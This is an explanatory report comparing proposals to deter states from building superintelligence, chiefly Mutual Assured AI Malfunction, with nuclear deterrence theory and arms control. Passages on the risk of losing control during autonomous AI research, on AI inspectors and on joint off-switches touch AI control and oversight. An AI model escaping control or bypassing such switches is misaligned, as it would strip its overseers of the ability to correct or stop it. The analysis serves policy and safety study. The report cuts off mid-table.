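# Proposals to deter states from building dangerous AI, compared with nuclear deterrence and arms control

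## What deterrence is and what "AI deterrence" refers to

Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The idea is older than nuclear weapons. Lawrence Freedman, in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021), traces it to criminology and to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who assumed that criminals weigh the likely punishment against the profit of the crime. Most of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American analysts had to work out what purpose nuclear weapons could serve if governments hardly dared to use them.

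Since 2025, several authors have proposed applying deterrence to artificial intelligence. A state would threaten to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects if those projects came too close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

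The question of AI deterrence arose because the United States and China are competing to build advanced AI, and some people fear that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe one future in which the US government races for unilateral control over AI development worldwide, and another in which states sabotage one another's projects, or threaten to, to prevent any state from gaining such control. They rate the risk of war as high in both. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built in the near term to cause human extinction and favours an international halt.

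AI is advancing quickly enough to make this urgent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the longest software tasks that models can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher reported in May 2025 that many experts expected them to succeed within a few years.

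### The parts of a deterrent threat

*Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), by David Abecassis, illustrates deterrence with the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. The United States is the deterring party, China is the deterred party, and the unwanted act is a large-scale attack on the island. The red line, the act that a state says or implies will trigger its threatened response, is the start of such an attack. The United States leaves this line implicit under a policy it calls strategic ambiguity. The threat is possible American military intervention and severe economic consequences.

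As a rough model, suppose that Beijing values the conquest of Taiwan at G, puts the chance of success at s, and expects a penalty C with probability p. Attacking looks attractive only if sG − pC is greater than V, the value Beijing places on not going to war. The defender can try to lower s, raise C or p, or raise V by making peace more bearable for the other side. People who think of deterrence only as making threats tend to forget the last option. All these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, which is the central point of *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), by Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. American strength could do little to deter Japan's leaders in 1941, because they had persuaded themselves that they could win a war against the United States and believed that the alternative was national ruin.

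Deterrence by denial deters an act by making it likely to fail, which lowers s. Examples are weapons for Taiwan's army and American forces close enough to help defeat a landing. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, such as sanctions on Chinese trade or, at the extreme, nuclear retaliation. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) is the classic source for the distinction. According to Mazarr, most of the classic studies conclude that denial is more reliable, since an attacker can see the forces in its path but may doubt that the defender will carry out a threat to punish. In practice the two overlap. American troops in Cold War Europe could not have stopped a full Soviet offensive, but Snyder thought them valuable because the Soviet Union would have had to mount a large attack and kill Americans, which made an American nuclear response more likely.

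A threat is credible when the other side believes the defender is both able and willing to carry it out. Willingness is usually harder to establish, because carrying out a threat tends to hurt whoever made it. During the Cold War, people asked whether an American president would really sacrifice New York for Paris. The same doubt applies to Taiwan, where the United States would again be fighting on someone else's behalf. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling looked for ways to take the choice out of the defender's hands, such as burning the bridges behind one's own army or setting a trip-wire that triggers the response automatically. Treaties and troops stationed abroad partly achieve this, but they are expensive, and few governments will promise an automatic war in peacetime. Cold War governments also often believed they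 had to stand firm in every dispute for any of their threats to be credible. Mazarr reports that later research has mostly discredited this belief. Leaders consider whether a defender would fight over the particular thing at stake, though its recent dealings with them also matter.

Vague red lines invite miscalculation. Before the Korean War in 1950, and again before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States did not make clear what it would do, and the attackers could imagine getting away with it. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country, and found no failure where Washington had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. It treats the attacker's motivation as even more important than clarity. A weakly motivated state is easy to deter, but an intensely motivated one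 may be impossible, and desperation seems to lie behind aggression more often than opportunism does. All of these cases concern attacks on territory, which both sides can usually recognise when they happen. A forbidden research programme would be harder to recognise.

An adversary can erode even a clear line by taking steps so small that none of them justifies the threatened response. Strategists call this salami tactics. Schelling's example is a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about without going any deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon the parent is calling out not to swim out of sight. A defender whose only response is war is poorly equipped to counter such tactics. One remedy is an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe. Freedman points out that escalation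 originally meant a limited fight running tragically out of control, and that strategists in the 1960s recast it as something a government could manage step by step. It was never clear whether governments could do so in practice.

### Compellence and assurance

Schelling coined the word compellence for the use of threats to make another party stop or undo what it is already doing. Compellence differs from deterrence in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters oncoming drivers by leaving them to decide whether to collide. To compel the parked driver to move, an oncoming driver has to go so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a crash. This threat is harder to arrange, and harder to believe until it is almost too late to avoid the crash.

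Compellence also needs a deadline, which deterrence does not, and a stopping point, because a demand to "go back" does not specify how far. A government that yields to a compellent threat does so in public and under pressure, with no guarantee that another demand will not follow. A threat against an AI project is deterrence if the project has not begun and compellence if it is already running.

Both kinds of threat depend on an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a reason to stop only if stopping means not being shot. An opponent that expects to be attacked whatever it does assigns a very low value to V in the sum above, so the threat makes it more likely to do what the threat was meant to prevent. Schelling thought that Western governments overlooked this because the assurance is implicit in ordinary deterrence, where each day that the other side stays put and is left alone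 is evidence that the promise is being kept.

### Second strike, mutual assured destruction and crisis stability

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. He considered matching the enemy's arsenal irrelevant. He also rejected the assumption, held by many people in the 1950s, including Winston Churchill, that nuclear weapons on both sides would deter war more or less automatically.

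Wohlstetter examined a journalist's claim that ten old American bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside a bomb's crater, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. Survival was only one of six requirements. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. After an attack, someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker who can reliably stop the force at any one of these points has little reason to fear retaliation.

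Ballistic missile submarines were very hard for an attacker to find, so they largely ensured that each superpower could retaliate after a first strike. The result was mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Washington and Moscow came to accept that neither could win a nuclear war, and they built arms control agreements on that basis.

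A balance of this kind can still break down in a crisis. The classic explanation is Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). Two adversaries may both prefer peace, yet each may be tempted to strike first for fear that the other will. Each also knows that the other has the same fear, which gives it a further reason to strike. Schelling asked whether a small initial probability of attack could multiply in this way even between rational players who understand their predicament. Crisis stability is the absence of this pressure to strike first. Hermann, writing on Soviet-American relations, defines it as mutual confidence that both sides still have very strong reasons not to launch a major attack, even when their main interests are suddenly and gravely threatened. Secure second-strike forces help because they leave little to gain from going first.

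The *Texas National Security Review* essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that specialists have never agreed on one definition of stability. It also describes how Schelling, while writing in favour of stability, advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 to plan any use of nuclear weapons as a contest of nerve and bargaining, with the destruction of targets incidental. The American official Paul Nitze objected that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might reply with six and the Americans with twelve, until one side decided to strike first with everything. Threats that work by raising the risk of war conflict with a policy of lowering it, and the classical theorists, who wanted both, never settled how to combine them.

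### Seven conditions for successful deterrence

From hundreds of studies Mazarr distils three things on which deterrence depends: how strongly the attacker is motivated, how clear the defender is about what it forbids and what it will do, and whether the attacker believes in the defender's capability and will. Abecassis draws on this work for a longer checklist, written with AI in mind:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
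2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the deterred party stands to gain.
7. The deterred party responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

An invasion of Taiwan works well as a red line. China could hardly land an army without starting an attack, the preparations would be difficult to hide, and both governments know what an invasion is. The doubts are about whether the United States is willing to act and how much Beijing wants the island. Abecassis's responsiveness condition requires only that the deterred party weigh consequences when it decides, even if imperfectly.

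The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a deterrent than as a test it must pass. Mazarr and colleagues record cases in which deterrence held although the adversary was highly motivated, the American commitment was ambiguous, or the local balance of forces favoured the other side. Failing to meet a condition therefore weakens a deterrent but does not always make it fail. The seven conditions do not include assurance, which Abecassis mentions only at the end, as a subject for further research. Schelling, however, treated assurance as half of every threat, and Mazarr finds some form of reassurance in almost every successful case.

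### Three meanings of "AI deterrence"

People use "AI deterrence" to mean at least three things. One is deterring a state from building advanced AI. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees serious obstacles to this. A government can hardly convey a clear threat about a capability that nobody can yet describe, and it may have no reliable sign that a rival is about to reach it. She allows that a credible threat to data centres, their energy supply or access to advanced chips might still affect a rival's calculations. She considers it more feasible to deter particular uses of military AI in particular situations.

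"AI deterrence" can also mean using AI to deter ordinary aggression, for instance with autonomous drones or faster intelligence analysis. Lonergan expects AI to both strengthen and weaken this kind of deterrence. Handing a decision to a machine may make a threat more believable, but if nobody can call the machine off, it undermines the assurance that the threat won't be carried out if the adversary complies.

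The remaining sense concerns AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. If AI let one side locate the other's nuclear forces almost perfectly, a first strike might destroy them, putting in doubt the second strike that MAD depends on. The analyst Edward Geist, whom Lonergan cites, expects roughly the opposite, that AI may help the side that is hiding and deceiving, and so let nuclear deterrence hold.

The rest of this report covers MAIM and competing proposals to deter states from developing dangerous AI. It discusses AI's effect on nuclear deterrence where the case for these proposals depends on it. For example, a state whose nuclear forces would survive anything a rival's AI could do has less to fear from falling behind, and less reason to risk a war by attacking the rival's data centres.

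## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal and its argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, makes the case for MAIM. It argues that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it can succeed. Such sabotage would be preventive, intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to one that a state believes is imminent.

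The argument is that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals, whether or not it can control the system. The rivals will therefore act to disable the project, and they will probably succeed because AI projects are hard to protect. States can foresee this, so they hold back from building superintelligence.

In the rough model of deterrence given earlier, an attacker compares sG − pC with V. G, the value of dominating the world, may be so large that no penalty C could outweigh it. The threat of sabotage mainly lowers s, the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds. MAIM is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters by threatening punishment.

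### Why a rival's superintelligence would be a threat

If the state keeps control of its AI, it could put superhuman AI scientists and engineers to work on weapons. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that detects nuclear submarines under the ocean and AI that designs a missile defence good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Either would undermine a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Whether AI could do such things is disputed, but a rival government would be afraid if it thought them likely enough.

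Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that once a state has a decisive strategic advantage, the pressures that normally hold governments to their word no longer apply to it.

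If the state loses control, the superintelligence endangers everyone, including the state's allies. This second possibility makes the argument more robust, because even a government that completely trusts American intentions has a reason to stop an American project if it doubts that the engineers can keep control. Governments that think AI will be easy to control still have to worry about who controls it.

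### Intelligence recursion

The fear of a sudden, overwhelming lead rests largely on what Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation. They distinguish it from research in which AI assists human scientists.

The paper's illustration begins with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer makes 10,000 copies and runs them around the clock. Together, the copies do the work of a million researchers. For comparison, Hendrycks put the number of researchers at OpenAI in March 2025 at about 200. The paper supposes a much smaller overall speed-up of ten times, which would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

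The gap between a million and ten allows for many things that would slow research. Copies of one system would tend to have similar ideas, and experiments take chips and time no matter how many researchers there are.

Even so, a tenfold speed-up would turn a small lead into a large one. If two countries are three months apart and the leader begins a recursion, it will have made another thirty months' worth of ordinary progress by the time the other reaches the same starting point. This is essentially how Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that the United States and China are only months apart, too close for either to gain a decisive advantage. Their answer depends on the speed-up lasting long enough and on the other country being unable to steal the leader's models in the meantime.

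A developer would also be most likely to lose control during a recursion, since humans would have little time to check what the AI systems were building. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who find falling behind intolerable might go ahead despite a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. If several states did so, the chance that at least one would lose control would be higher still.

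### From espionage to open hostilities

A maiming attack is any act of sabotage or force meant to disable a rival's AI project. The paper's escalation ladder starts below that level, with spying:

1. Espionage, by which intelligence agencies learn what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a project. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
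3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or on the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres. The authors expect some leaders to consider these but think them probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or climbs the ladders that already exist for conventional and nuclear conflict.

The lower rungs matter most to the argument because states already use them. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on it, even when the stakes are low. Delaney extends the ladder to assassinating researchers and to high-altitude nuclear detonations that would wreck electronics across a continent, but thinks each rung is much less likely than the one below it.

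In an appended Q&A, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks, but they want states to be able to carry them out. In the interview, Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to improve its spying on foreign AI programmes and to develop cyberattacks against data centres and their power supply. A government with effective cyberattacks would need missiles less, and its threat would be easier to believe.

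### Why states could not simply protect their projects

A state would struggle to escape the dilemma by making its project invulnerable. Data centres above ground cannot withstand modern missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years. It would also use money that the project needs for chips. Cooling an enormous supercomputer underground would be hard, as would replacing its chips when better ones appear. Meanwhile, rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the state values. A finished bunker would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

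Keeping a superpower's spies out would be just as hard, according to Hendrycks. Many of the top researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. The companies would lose much of their workforce if they dismissed these researchers or required everyone to hold a security clearance. He thought this level of security would take many years to achieve and make the companies less competitive.

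All of this concerns cost and delay, which may be enough in a close race, because a state that stops to build fortifications falls behind. The argument is weaker for a state with a comfortable lead, or for one that learns to spread its training runs over many sites so that no single attack could stop them.

### A prediction and a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that MAIM is already the default condition, and that it needs no treaty, only that states understand the position they are all in. They also maintain that states should preserve this condition and make it safer. Delaney calls the first claim "descriptive" MAIM and the second "normative" MAIM. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, someone might expect China to sabotage American data centres but regard that as a disaster to avoid, while someone else might welcome such a deterrent but doubt that any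 government would dare to apply it.

Hendrycks qualified the descriptive claim within two weeks of publication, telling Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think China was considering the idea. He expected more decision-makers to take superintelligence seriously as AI advanced, and to draw the strategic conclusions then. A threat cannot deter if neither side has thought of it, so in March 2025 MAIM was at most a possible future default.

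The prediction and the policy also support each other. If sabotage deters only when governments expect it, telling them to expect it helps create the deterrent. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, openly wants this and has urged policymakers to carry out the strategy.

Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If both hold, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. His main doubts are about what governments will believe and dare to do.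 He thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He also notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, but that physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

The estimate is one person's judgement, and it measures something slightly different from deterrence. If the threat worked perfectly, the United States would hold back and China would never attack, so Delaney's second premise, which requires damaging attacks, would be false even though MAIM had succeeded.

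### Keeping the standoff stable

This standoff would be dangerous if left alone, because governments would be guessing at one another's AI projects and might attack on a rumour. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures to make it safer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the AI powers clarify the escalation ladder among themselves, as nuclear rivals mapped the steps that might lead to a launch. Each side should know that the other is ready to sabotage its AI projects, and roughly how. A cyberattack on a data centre would then be less likely to be mistaken for the start of a war.

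They also recommend building large data centres in remote places. During the Cold War, American strategists came to favour "city avoidance", aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of populations. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to electricity, since disabling a power plant that also serves a city would harm many more people than disabling one that serves only a data centre. Remote siting makes an attack less catastrophic and so easier to contemplate. Hendrycks wants both effects because he wants the threat to be credible and minimally escalatory.

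The ban on fortification would require states to leave some of their most valuable assets exposed. It is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. If one state began burying its data centres, its rivals might think it was preparing a bid for dominance, and might attack before the work was finished. Even false reports of such work could start a crisis, so the paper favours a formal understanding that no state will attempt it.

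Inspection would help states tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. The two may look much the same from the outside, and a government that cannot tell them apart may attack both or neither. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand access. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory.

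Companies and governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors read their code, so the paper suggests using AI as the inspector. An on-site AI system would examine the code and the operators' commands, then report only whether the facility was complying with agreed limits. This restriction would protect secrets that a human inspector might remember or leak. The paper calls the idea speculative. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI, which is itself difficult to verify.

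Joint off-switches would go further by giving rivals a shared way to shut down a dangerous project. A government that could stop a recursion this way would not have to choose between tolerating it and attacking it. The switch would need to be very hard to bypass, and the project's owner would have to accept that a rival could interrupt its most valuable AI work.

Finally, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for states to stop the smuggling of AI chips. Deterrence works only on those who weigh consequences, and a terrorist group or reckless regime with a large hidden stock of chips might not. Hendrycks expects that the United States and China can cooperate on this because neither gains from the spread of dangerous capabilities.

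### Rival strategies, and the case against a "Manhattan Project"

The paper rejects three other approaches. One is the hands-off strategy, which would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters fear that regulation would slow American companies and let China win. They would sell chips to anyone who can pay and publish the most capable models openly. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider this a serious security policy, because it would supply chips and models to rivals and terrorists.

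A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development immediately or when tests reveal a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that armed forces want exactly these abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. This objection applies only to an unenforced halt. A treaty with inspections and a credible threat behind it would have much in common with MAIM.

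The monopoly strategy has attracted more interest in Washington and gets more attention in the paper. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a push for superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Such a programme would aim to build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in the month the paper came out.

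Hendrycks and colleagues think an American Manhattan Project for AI would fail because rivals would detect it. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but nobody could hide a trillion-dollar data centre from satellites. Hendrycks said in the interview that foreign governments would also notice if several hundred leading researchers suddenly went missing. China would then have strong reasons to sabotage the project, since it would fear both American domination and the consequences if the Americans lost control of the AI. An attempt to secure American supremacy could therefore end in a conflict that leaves the United States less safe.

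Hendrycks and Schmidt also argued that Washington could not count on a long lead. They opened an opinion article in *Time*, "The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI", with the January 2025 release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that they took as a warning about the state of the race. They recalled that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only about four years.

The US government has continued to speak of winning. The November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a critical opinion article in Common Dreams. The order is about using AI to speed up scientific research, so it is not the programme the MAIM paper warns against. But in September 2026, when a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry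 should slow down, he replied that "Whoever wins AI wins." Such statements would do little to reassure a rival government that took MAIM seriously.

### Nonproliferation, competitiveness and the end of the standoff

Deterrence is one part of a larger strategy, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks explained that nonproliferation and deterrence address different AI capabilities. AI with expert skill in virology would offer a superpower little that it wants, but it might help terrorists make a pathogen, so superpowers share an interest in keeping it from them. AI that can find nuclear submarines would give one superpower an advantage over another, and he expects superpowers to threaten sabotage over this kind of capability.

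According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the nonproliferation measures include tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of powerful models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and having developers build in safeguards against misuse. Chip tracking also serves deterrence, because states that know where the chips are know where a large project could be under way. Guarding the weights could hinder deterrence if companies did it too well. Hendrycks accepts protection against terrorists but thinks that preventing superpowers from learning anything would make the standoff less stable.

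Competitiveness means using AI for national strength without racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States adopt AI in its armed forces and manufacture advanced chips at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the current supply. It also calls for laws to govern AI agents and policies to limit political unrest as automation spreads. Hendrycks does not expect companies to slow down voluntarily. He hopes the rivalry will move into robotics, chips and drones, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after each had given up hope of a nuclear monopoly. In the model of deterrence, this raises V, since a state with other ways to prosper loses less by not bidding for dominance.

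Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last forever, and they do not rule out superintelligence. They think geopolitics may prevent a recursion in the near term. If humanity later chooses to attempt one, they want it done in a controlled environment, with long preparation and close oversight, and without the competitive pressure that leads people to accept high risks. Hendrycks suggested in the interview that states might permit a recursion if they had agreed to share the benefits or if several of them ran it together, but he placed this much later.

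On the hoped-for path, as Delaney describes it, the United States and China slowly increase their AI capabilities together, and each can still sabotage the other. He says the value of this path depends partly on whether researchers use the extra time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and partly on how one compares a future shared with China to one that the United States dominates. He weighs both considerations against the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war.

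### What changed in September 2025

By September 2025 the paper had drawn considerable criticism. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, wrote a reply that changed the proposal in several ways.

In March, MAIM meant the default condition. Hendrycks and Khoja now describe the default as unstructured attacks on rival projects, which the right measures could turn into a more stable deterrent called MAIM. This lets them attribute the danger of escalation to the race for superintelligence and credit MAIM with reducing that danger. It also makes their argument rely less on prediction and more on policy, because the deterrent now depends on stabilising measures that were previously presented as improvements to a deterrent that already worked.

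They are also more definite about the red line, writing that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They consider a threshold such as "AGI" too vague to guide anyone. They still defend some ambiguity about exactly when a state would act, and expect governments to reduce it through continuing talks.

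In the essay, Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish MAIM more sharply from nuclear retaliation. States would disable a threatening project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and the threat of sabotage could deter even if nobody could prove who had carried it out. They call this pre-emption, though it is prevention in the sense used here. They argue that it is legitimate because a bid for total dominance can itself be considered an act of war, which makes sabotage self-defence. Few governments currently see it that way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

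Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to keep racing. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose less risky methods if threats focused on recursion. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions and give others grounds for stronger action. These would be benefits, but a state that keeps going under attack has not been deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect that, in practice, no state that foresaw such a response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

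Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a stopgap that needs to hold "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. Wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt they could not verify, and governments will not build an inspection system without a strong reason. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give governments that reason. States would begin with the spies and hackers they already have, and inspections could later take over part of their work.

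## Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

The case for MAIM assumes that a state with superintelligence could threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed rival. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that to gain a decisive strategic advantage over such a rival, a state would have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks that even a state that alone possessed powerful AI would probably not achieve this.

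North Korea shows that a state with a small nuclear arsenal can resist much richer opponents. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Yet they have little power to coerce it. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conventional conflict between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so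 he can outbid richer opponents. AI-driven economic growth would not change this as long as the weaker side could still retaliate.

To escape the auction, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, block the order to launch them, or shoot down any the rival launched.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, but the ocean distorts sound and is full of other noise. Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

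AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, such as sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines large constellations of radar satellites, and satellites that use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. The satellites would give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. The attacker would need to know where every submarine was at the same moment and destroy them all within minutes.

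The defender could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China could protect their submarines by keeping them close to home. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put some in Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another twenty years. Any such forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research.

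From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear force.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews can move the trucks at night or under cloud, and hide them in tunnels, beneath bridges or under netting.

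Finding mobile missile launchers suits AI better than finding submarines does. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and public parades provide plenty of pictures for training AI to recognise the launchers. In most published models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the area where a launcher might be, so AI would only need to shrink that area until the attacker has enough warheads to cover it, rather than find each truck's exact position.

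Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that the defender's countermeasures are often cheap and do not require advanced AI. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys and drive its launchers faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites used to find the launchers, although that might start the war it feared.

### Missile defence

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a defence must track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. AI could improve the tracking and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But the AI would have to learn what enemy decoys look like partly from missile tests, which the enemy could alter to mislead it.

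A state facing better defences could build more missiles or use ones that manoeuvre in flight. It could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, reasoning that if smugglers can move large volumes of drugs across a border, they might be able to move bombs too.

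Missile defence would be more useful after a first strike, when it would have to stop only the surviving weapons. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* finds this combination more plausible than either a perfect strike or a perfect defence. But the defences would take years to build, and in that time the rival could add warheads or sabotage the work.

### Attacking command systems

Winter-Levy finds cyberattack the hardest route to assess. The American system for detecting an attack and sending launch orders has more than 150 components, some already vulnerable. AI that is very good at finding software flaws might blind a rival's early warning system or delay its launch orders.

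The defender can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and keep several independent ways of sending an order. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An attacker also could not safely test its malware on the real network, since the defender might discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, even though the network's details are secret.

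Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that command systems can recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A cyberattack would mainly give the attacker time to do so.

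### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 90%.

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike is worthwhile only if the state stands to gain more than (I + (1 − q)D)/q, where q is the probability of complete success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the up-front cost of attacking. The table applies the formula to the 100 launchers, leaving out I.

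| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Gain needed to justify the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 × D |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.11 × D |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 × D |

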